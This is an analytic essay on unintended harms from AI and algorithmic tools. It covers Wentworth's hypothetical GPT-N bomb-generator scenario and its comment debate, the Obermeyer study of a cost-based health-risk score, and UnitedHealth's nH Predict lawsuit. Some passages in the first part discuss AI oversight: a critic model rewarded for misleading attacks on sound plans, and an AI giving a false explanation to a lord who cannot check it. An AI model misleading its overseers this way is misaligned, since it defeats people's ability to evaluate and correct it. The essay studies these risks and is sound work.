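The single-actor test gives different answers before and after the plans are published. Beforehand, the user could have kept them private, or the company that runs GPT-N could have built in a check. Afterwards, no one person can do much. If 100 million households own a generator and one in a million contains somebody who would turn it into a bomb, there will be about 100 bombs, and talking one of them out of it would still leave about 99. The harm becomes structural when the plans are published, even though nobody's incentives have changed.

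### Why the check should come from the designer

Some people propose making AI safer by allowing it only reversible actions. Wentworth objects that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that shares none is of little use.

Warning people about a dangerous design can also spread knowledge of how to misuse it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. To persuade many colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The person who published the generator plans would face the same dilemma, because a recall notice that gave the reason would tell every owner that the generator had a dangerous use.

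Somebody therefore has to find the danger beforehand, and Wentworth thinks it is a mistake to rely on users. A table saw is usually safe in an adult's hands because everyone can see what the blade might do. But people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to reason through, where the dangers are least likely to be obvious. Users do think to ask some questions, particularly about their own safety, but asking what strangers might do with a design comes less naturally. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted a journalist's account of a hobbyist who built a small nuclear fusor with guidance from Anthropic's Claude, including how not to die while building it.

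Some table saws now stop when skin touches the blade, and Wentworth wants AI designers to build in similar protection. Wentworth compares a safety check to the roll of a die. If designers leave a problem to users, somebody rolls at every use and eventually a roll comes out badly, whereas designers who deal with the problem themselves roll only once, and a good result settles it for every later use.

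Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose one use in 100 produces a design with a hidden danger, and users miss one danger in ten. Each use then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a dangerous design, and the chance of at least one release in $n$ uses is

$$P_{\text{users}} = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

Now suppose the designers' check has a 20 percent chance of being useless, in which case it misses every dangerous design, and otherwise it catches them all. Then

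$$P_{\text{designer}} = 0.2 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.01)^n\right)$$

| Uses | Chance of at least one release, users check | Chance of at least one release, built-in check | Average releases, users check | Average releases, built-in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 12.7% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 20% | 10 | 20 |

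The built-in check releases twice as many dangerous designs on average, because a failure affects every user, but four times out of five it releases none. If the danger were only a generator that kept blowing fuses, the average would matter most, and it would be better to leave the check to users. With a bomb, the first release does most of the damage, so the built-in check is better for a widely used system. The die-roll argument therefore depends heavily on Wentworth's earlier point that nobody can take back the information once it is released.

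It also assumes a single designer. If ten companies build such systems independently, each with a 20 percent chance of a useless check, the chance that at least one check is useless is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) expects that many organisations will build systems with weaker safeguards or none, whatever is technically possible. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches "safe" for fire. Societies instead rely on fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

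### Asking the model what to ask

A designer who never thinks of bombs won't build a check for them. Wentworth accepts this, and argues only that relying on designers to ask the right question once is much better than relying on every user to ask it every time.

Perhaps the model could raise the question of dangerous uses itself. In the comments on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a 2022 post by Wentworth, the commenter William_S suggests training a model to criticise proposed actions. It would receive a reward of 1 if its critique left people unhappy with the expected outcome, and 0 otherwise. Nobody would have to mention bombs, because the reward would favour raising whatever put people off the plan. As William_S admits, it would also encourage misleading attacks on good plans, so people would need further rounds of evaluation or debate to identify the sound critiques.

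Wentworth doubts that people could always tell which critique to believe. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, another of Wentworth's 2022 posts, imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns the lord that the powder will explode, while another says the enemy is performing a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and testing the first claim would mean mixing explosives at home. The generator's user is probably better off than the lord, because physicists could check a warning about bombs once somebody had raised it. If no living expert understood the danger, the user would be in the lord's position.

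This approach also requires the model to foresee the danger. Another commenter, leogao, distinguishes side effects that an AI foresees, those it could have foreseen with more care, and those it would have missed even if it tried its hardest. GPT-N's bomb belongs with the foreseeable effects, because Wentworth stipulates that the model would have answered correctly if asked. No question from a user or a designer would have revealed a danger that the model couldn't foresee.

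### Whether accident rates can keep falling

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's scheme, replied under Wentworth's post that nothing is inherently safe. For example, people don't give knives to babies, even though knives are tools. The usual argument for tool AI is only that a tool would not work against its users, and ordinary accidents don't refute that. Shah wanted an argument that the harm was likely and serious enough to justify action.

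Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake when landing, until somebody put a little rubber wheel on that lever. The story supports blaming the design for a predictable error, but it doesn't answer Shah's question about size, because it doesn't show how many of the mistakes people make with AI would be as bad as a bomb. Another commenter raised roughly this doubt, asking whether mistakes with powerful tools would resemble thermonuclear weapons or generally look different.

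Shah also disputed that accidents were inevitable. Accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and they could keep falling towards zero. In the dice analogy, people would roll less and less often, so the total number of rolls would stay limited no matter how much time passed.

Shah's hope is mathematically possible, but it depends on care reducing the risk per use faster than use grows. If the expected number of dangerous releases is 0.1 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all time is 0.2, which gives about an 82 percent chance ($e^{-0.2}$) that none ever happens. But if the number of uses doubles every year while the risk per use halves, the expected number stays at 0.1 a year, and the chance of 30 years without a release is only about 5 percent ($e^{-3}$).

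Aviation shows the kind of progress Shah has in mind. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. But everyone notices a plane crash, and airlines suffer for it immediately. Nielsen expects markets to do worse when harms take a long time to appear or fall on third parties. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* points out that laboratory tests of the fuel could not have shown the damage it did, because the problem appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

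The generator would likewise pass any test of whether it generates power. Shah's reply is convincing for dangers that cause small accidents first, since people can learn from those, but much weaker for a danger that has no warning signs until somebody builds a warhead. Shah accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought it fine to rely on people for some of it in the short term.

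### Misuse in a vulnerable world

Another commenter under the post says that the scenario is about a dangerous technology reaching everyone, not about misalignment. In the commenter's view, misuse of that technology could end the world even if researchers had solved alignment. The commenter would keep model weights private and tightly control what released models can do.

The phrase "vulnerable world" comes from Bostrom, who pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that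 condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

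Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability fit parts of the generator story. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation inadvertently. The generator first resembles this type, since everyone involved believes its benefits outweigh its harms. But people then set off the bombs deliberately, which makes it a Type-1 vulnerability, where mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it make devastation extremely likely.

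The commenter is therefore right about how the story ends. But as a reply in the same thread explains, controlling access to GPT-N would not be enough to prevent that ending, because a small, carefully chosen group that wanted to help the world might also ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs.

One commenter objects that the scenario treats design as the only hurdle and ignores the difficulty of obtaining materials. Nielsen notes that at least two people outside government programmes have developed plausible designs for nuclear weapons, and that the bottleneck is fissile material, which remains fairly well controlled. The thought experiment avoids this bottleneck by assuming that a useful household machine already contains what a bomb needs. That would be an unlucky coincidence, so a literal version of the scenario is less likely than the story makes it seem. Nielsen prefers to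 ask how vulnerable the world is, and the answer for any given design would depend on what else a bomb-maker had to obtain.

### Whether the AI matters at all

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, asked Wentworth whether the same story applied to a human inventor who designs the generator after years of effort. Wentworth basically agreed, and said the important thing was for a system's ability to notice subtle problems to grow along with its ability to design things.

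Human experts do miss such problems. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Nielsen cites the test as a deadly possibility that excellent scientists failed to anticipate. Byrnes suggested ordinary remedies for inventors, such as training courses, structured interviews and red teams, whose members look for ways a design could go wrong. These would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and Byrnes added that no AI could eliminate it either, since no AI will ever be omniscient.

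People can make this error without an AI, but an AI can make it more common. An inventor who spends years on a reactor learns a lot of physics and has time to notice what else the reactor could do. Someone who gets the design from GPT-N doesn't learn these things in the process. Nielsen also worries that a superintelligent AI might uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Byrnes's training courses would then have to reach everyone who could ask an AI for a design.

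### Misaligned with whom

Whether the user and GPT-N are misaligned when taken together depends on whose wishes one compares them with. They did exactly what the request called for. They also acted against the interests of the public, who now live among potential warheads. The user is harder to place, being half of the combined system and also somebody who would have rejected the outcome. (It is doubtful that the pair amounts to an agent, since neither half need pursue anything further once the plans are online.)

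Wentworth traces such failures to two human limits. People don't fully understand what they want, and they can't fully work out the consequences of a change. Only the second limit matters here, because the user had no hidden wish to make warheads widely available. The design met the user's request but went against what the user would have wanted with better information.

A simple test is to imagine telling the user about the bomb just before publication. If the user would have kept the plans private, the pair was misaligned with both its user and the public. If the user would have published anyway for the sake of cheap power, the pair was misaligned only with the public. Publishing after the warning would also be at least reckless, whereas publishing without it was at most negligent.

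The two users need different safeguards. One commenter under Wentworth's post proposes a system that helps only when it is confident that the user both wants something and understands its implications. If asked for a generator, it would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved of the consequences for society. The same commenter also considers an agent that infers people's values and acts on them, but warns that it might pursue a flawed approximation of those values, become overconfident or manipulate people. A system that checks for understanding would stop the first user. The second user already understands and approves of the consequences, so stopping them would require a check that doesn't depend on the user's consent.

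## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The fusion generator is imaginary, but tools in everyday use have also done harm that nobody thought to look for. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score accurately predicted how much each patient would cost, and for that reason it ranked many Black patients below healthier White patients.

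### How the score chose patients

The score served "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so a hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most. But benefit is hard to predict, because one would have to know how each patient would do with the programme and without it. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit the most. Need is hard to measure too, so the manufacturer had its software predict total medical spending in the coming year. The target was two steps away from what the hospitals cared about:

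$$\text{benefit from the programme} \;\to\; \text{need for care} \;\to\; \text{cost of care}$$

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background information and decided whether to enrol them.

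This makes the score a clear example of a narrow optimizer. The manufacturer set the target, the software predicted it, and hospitals and doctors acted on the result. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely explain a bias in commercial software, because companies keep its workings secret. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

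They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. A score $R$ is calibrated for an outcome $Y$ if patients with equal scores have the same average outcome whatever their race:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Among the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the gap in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6 percent difference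 in the death rate, and the gap in diabetes severity implies a 30 percent difference.

To see how this affected admission, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

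The simulation behind the 46.5 percent figure used the patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no software could have known in advance. It also moved only Black patients up, although some sick White patients must have missed the cut-off as well. The figure therefore measures the size of the gap, and a hospital that bought a better score should expect a smaller change.

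The study measured who qualified for the programme, not how many people became sicker because they missed it. Those who missed it were harmed if the programmes work, as most health systems believe they do. They lost extra help, but the score did not reduce anyone's ordinary care.

### Why accuracy did not help

A correct prediction of cost can lead to the wrong choice of patient. Carol and Denise, two invented patients, each have four equally severe chronic conditions. Carol lives near a clinic and sees her specialists on schedule. Denise works shifts, takes two buses to the doctor and often has to cancel. The health system therefore spends $3,000 a year on each of Carol's conditions but only $2,250 on each of Denise's, which comes to $12,000 for Carol and $9,000 for Denise. The programme takes anyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000, so if both predictions are correct, it accepts Carol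 and excludes Denise, even though they are equally ill.

| | Carol | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Yearly spending per condition | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| Predicted cost, correct to the dollar | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Qualifies at $10,000 | Yes | No |

Denise would qualify only with a fifth condition, which would bring her cost to $11,250. In general, if spending per condition is $k_C$ for patients like Carol and $k_D$ for patients like Denise, then at equal scores the second group is sicker by the ratio

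$$\frac{k_C}{k_D} = \frac{3000}{2250} \approx 1.33$$

More data or a better model would not get Denise admitted, because the prediction of her cost is already perfect. A worse model might admit her. For example, a crude model that used only the number of conditions would predict the average cost, $10,500, for both women. It would be wrong by $1,500 each time, but it would admit them both.

Black patients in the study generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The difference was still $1,144 between patients with the same particular illnesses. Black patients' care also involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

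Earlier research suggests several causes, but Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. Low-income patients have trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have reasons to distrust the health system. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

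Leaving race out of the inputs could not solve this, since past spending was an input and already reflected the difference. Medicine has recently been dealing with a separate problem, formulas that adjust a result for the patient's race. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from these formulas, but that reform would have made no difference to this score.

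### Training on a different target

If the choice of target caused the gap, changing only the target should shrink it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data in the same way, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They then looked at the patients each predictor placed in the top 3 percent.

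| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions selected nearly twice the share of Black patients that the cost model did, and the patients it selected accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost. It was somewhat less accurate on total cost, but that matters only if the hospital's priority is total cost.

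Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. But they add that the programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a poor proxy for savings as well as for need, and a hospital that wanted only to save money should have preferred the second predictor, which also selected more Black patients than the first.

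After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which they do not name. The company repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result, which suggests that the first finding was not due to an unusual hospital. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then suggested changing only the model's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

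Even a score that predicted illness perfectly would rely on the first step in the chain, the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. Some of them may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

Doctors corrected very little of the score's racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent. Doctors could not enrol whomever they liked, since eligibility also depended on factors such as where a patient received care. Still, human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer judges patients mainly by the score.

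### Whether "accident" is the right word

The word "accident" fits this case awkwardly, because the software behaved exactly as its makers intended, although they did not intend the result. No evidence suggests that anyone at the company or the hospital wanted to keep sick Black patients out of the programme, so it wasn't misuse either. But people chose the proxy and could have checked its effects.

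David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the word "accident" for roughly this reason. Krueger was writing in 2023 about AI that might cause human extinction, but the argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger thinks the word makes a harm sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and nobody took it seriously enough. It excuses researchers and companies who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" is also misleading, in Krueger's view, because it implies malice, and hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. Krueger mainly objects to treating the two words as the only options.

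Several people replied that accidents can be somebody's fault. John Wentworth, who wrote the fusion story, associates the word with industrial accidents, which usually involve an obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" is the word that sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing all of them to be less careful.

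Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some word for harm that the people who switched a system on did not want. Newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains, and Byrnes has found this assumption hard to shift even after many corrections. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

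Another commenter had proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger expected this to backfire, because a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would recall nothing that felt reckless in a normal day at work and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. He also expected it to shift attention from the properties of the AI to the developers' psychology. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

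The cost score supports Bensinger's point. Its developers predicted cost, as the rest of the industry did, and they did it well by the usual tests. It is hard to imagine that the work felt negligent to them.

Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" suggests to different people, as Byrnes suspected. Another commenter noted that the term is going out of use in road safety because it seems to excuse drivers, while in aviation it means only an unplanned and unwanted loss. But there is also a real disagreement. Calling a harm an accident means that nobody wanted it, but leaves open whether anybody should have seen it coming, which for the cost score is the harder and more useful question. The replies are right that the word is compatible with blame, but Krueger is also right that a choice between "accident" and "misuse" leaves out the question of foresight. Seb Farquhar suggested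 that negligent but unintended harms belong between the two, and that seems the best place for this one.

### Before and after October 2019

The five-level legal scale can place the case more exactly. The level depends on the date, because people knew more after the study appeared.

Before then, the manufacturer was probably negligent. Researchers had known for at least two decades that US health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The manufacturer could have checked how this affected its score with existing methods, by comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score. It evidently had the data to do so, since it reproduced the finding once somebody asked.

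The company also has a fair defence, because cost was the standard target across the industry, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools in 2016, it graded them on how well they predicted cost, so a developer who consulted the profession's own standard would have found nothing wrong. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that, several years later, there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use were biased. This makes the negligence milder but doesn't remove it, because a whole industry can overlook the same thing and the missing check was simple.

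Other people had less chance of noticing the problem. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes what three groups may have missed. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a cost-based score. Compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit it. Doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. A doctor in that position is close to the pure accident end of the scale, although the hospital as a whole held both the scores and the medical records that would have exposed the problem.

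After October 2019, ignorance is a much weaker defence. A developer who has read the study and keeps total cost as the target without checking is knowingly taking a risk, which is recklessness. A developer who checks, finds the gap and keeps selling the score is causing a known side effect, the level just below intent. The company in the study did neither, but confirmed the result and began work on a new target. A hospital that buys a cost-based score today without asking about the gap is negligent at best. Harm from the same code, run on the same claims, could be classed as mild negligence in 2018 and as a known side effect in 2020.

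Under the single-actor test, the harm from this score looks like a negligent accident, because one company could have prevented it by choosing another target. The 84 percent reduction shows roughly how much of the harm that choice would have prevented. But the risk of such scores also had structural causes that one careful company could not remove. Its competitors used cost too, so a hospital that switched supplier would probably have bought a score with the same fault. No software company created the difference in spending, which would remain if all these tools disappeared.

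### US rules since 2019

US regulators have since written rules for such tools, though the rules focus on inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools". According to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, the term covers tools that assess a patient's health or determine eligibility, whether or not they are automated. It excludes tools for scheduling, staffing and similar tasks.

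The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), gives hospitals and other covered organisations two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that have inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools. HHS explained in a letter to these organisations that the rule does not prescribe the steps they have to take.

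A hospital would have to identify the 2019 score because it used age and sex, though not race. This is partly luck, because a manufacturer could remove age and sex, keep total cost as the target, and rank patients in much the same unfair way without triggering the duty. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but nobody would have a specific duty to check for it. A rule aimed at this fault would also depend on what the tool predicts and whether that quantity means the same thing for different groups of patients.

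A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force.

A second change concerns unintended harms more directly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations under it used to cover "disparate impact", meaning a neutral-looking practice that affects one group worse, whatever its purpose. In July 2026 HHS ended that liability. It will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, and will treat statistical disparities as one kind of evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit services for older people, points out that private individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the new rule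 effectively leaves them without recourse under that law.

A score that disadvantages Black patients without anyone intending it is close to a textbook case of disparate impact, and it would now be very hard to challenge under Title VI. LeadingAge notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it leaves the rule on clinical tools unchanged. But the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, describes Section 1557 as built on the same disparate-impact model, and it is uncertain how firmly HHS will pursue unintended effects under that section after rejecting them under Title VI. It is also unclear how a seller who knows the score is biased would be treated. The legal scale puts a known side effect right next to intent, but a regulator looking for intentional discrimination may want evidence that somebody desired the result.

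State law may go further. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain that their civil rights laws still forbid unjustified disparate impacts, including in health care. Their description covers practices that needlessly harm a group when a less harmful option is available. Such a case would need evidence like the retraining experiments, which show that a less harmful option existed and how it would have affected accuracy.

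Hospitals can also act without waiting for a regulator. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor AI tools have the most direct leverage over them. The paper offers a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and sample contract clauses. The value of auditing a score like this one would depend on which outcome the auditor checked, because an audit that compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have passed it.

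## A predicted length of stay used to end insurance coverage

Insurers use predictions when deciding how long to keep paying for care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Former employees and patients accuse UnitedHealth of treating these estimates as deadlines for ending coverage. UnitedHealth denies this, and a federal lawsuit over the claim is unresolved.

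The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount per person, so the insurer keeps more when care costs less. The insurer must still cover what traditional Medicare covers, which can include up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a nursing home stay under traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home care visits.

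### From a prediction to a deadline

Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from Ross and Herman's (2023) articles for the health news site STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes collected in *Finalist*. A case manager at NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and predicts the patient's therapy hours, length of stay and discharge date. This is an ordinary forecast, and several former employees found it useful, but they objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020.

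According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the predicted days. In 2023 it cut this to less than 1 percent. The limit applied to the total across a case manager's patients:

$$\sum_i a_i \le 1.01 \sum_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of days the tool predicted for patient $i$, and $a_i$ is the number of days the patient stayed.

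Case managers could not end coverage themselves. They gathered the records, ran the tool, and either requested more time or recommended a denial. One of NaviHealth's physicians then decided. But the former case managers told STAT that the company refused most of their requests for more time, and that they risked discipline if they missed the length-of-stay target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including that target, and for falling behind on paperwork. NaviHealth also directed staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. In a training document, staff were told they could reply "Why would this patient be any different?" if a nursing home argued that a patient was not ready.

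The tool bases its estimate on how long similar people stayed, and roughly half of any group will recover more slowly than its typical member. Past stays are also a poor proxy for the care people needed, much as cost was a poor proxy for illness. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost-based score, told STAT that some patients leave nursing homes because they can't pay, and the tool learns from those stays too.

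### One slow recovery

Margaret, an invented patient, is 82 and has broken her hip. The tool predicts a 17-day stay, but an infection slows her recovery and she needs 30 days. Her case manager has nine other patients, each also predicted to stay 17 days, so the predicted total is 170 days and the 1 percent limit is 171.7.

| What happens | Total days | Above the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All ten leave on the predicted day | 170 | 0% |
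| Margaret stays 30 days, the others 17 | 183 | 7.6% |
| Margaret leaves on day 18, the others on day 17 | 171 | 0.6% |
| Margaret stays 30 days, but another patient goes back to hospital after 4 | 170 | 0% |

If the case manager gets Margaret the time she needs, the total goes well over the limit, even though the other nine forecasts were perfect. If Margaret's coverage ends on day 18, the case manager meets the target and Margaret must pay for the remaining 12 days, go home too early or appeal.

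The last row follows from the 2023 document, which included "short stays" in the total. These happen when patients choose to recover at home or return to hospital quickly. A patient who became too ill for the nursing home would therefore leave the case manager more days for other patients.

NaviHealth told STAT that the 1 percent target used company-wide data and was one of several measures. If staff missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but would not apply it to any one patient's care or judge an employee by it in isolation. This matters a great deal, because the same limit is reasonable for a large company and nearly meaningless for one employee. Suppose the predictions are right on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 50 percent (an invented figure). If nobody cuts any stay short, the chance of exceeding the limit through luck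 alone is roughly:

| Patients counted | Chance of exceeding the 3% limit | Chance of exceeding the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 38% | 46% |
| 400 | 12% | 34% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 2% |

STAT observed one case manager who had 27 patients. With that many patients, a case manager who always gave them as long as they needed would miss the 1 percent target nearly half the time. Lynch said her managers held her personally to the target.

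### What the evidence supports

Judges have ruled on some individual denials. Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. In 2019 her insurer, a NaviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, though she could not dress herself or get to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. At least one insurer was therefore following the estimates closely before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth.

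UnitedHealth's own insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, covered Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to stay off it for at least six weeks, but the tool predicted a 15-day nursing home stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted end of her stay. The bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to cover her treatment in full. Such rulings establish that a patient qualified for care, but not why the insurer concluded otherwise.

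The main evidence for that is the internal documents and the former employees' accounts, which UnitedHealth disputes. It told STAT that medical directors make all denials using Medicare's criteria, and that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. NaviHealth described the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and caregivers what help a patient may need.

According to the Senate report, written by the subcommittee's majority staff, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent over the same period. For nursing homes that provide skilled care, the rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. NaviHealth's first full year of handling those requests for UnitedHealthcare was 2022.

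These figures cover requests for advance approval, so they do not measure how often UnitedHealthcare ended a stay early. They also do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. The staff call the figures troubling whether software or human discretion produced them. The staff also found a 2022 presentation in which NaviHealth employees complete nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare replied that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions.

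The best-known figure, 90 percent, is the weakest. It comes from the patients' lawsuit, which alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes social media posts that turned this figure into a "90% error rate" for the AI. But a reversal rate covers only the denials that people appeal, and across Medicare Advantage, patients contested fewer than one in ten refused requests in 2022. If 1,000 patients receive denials, 100 appeal and 90 win, then 90 of the denials were wrong and nobody has reviewed the other 900 on appeal. Some of those 900 patients may have had weak cases, and others may have been too ill to appeal.

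### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The lawsuit began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it, and knew it was inaccurate. They also allege that UnitedHealth sent new denials to patients who won appeals, until the patients gave up.

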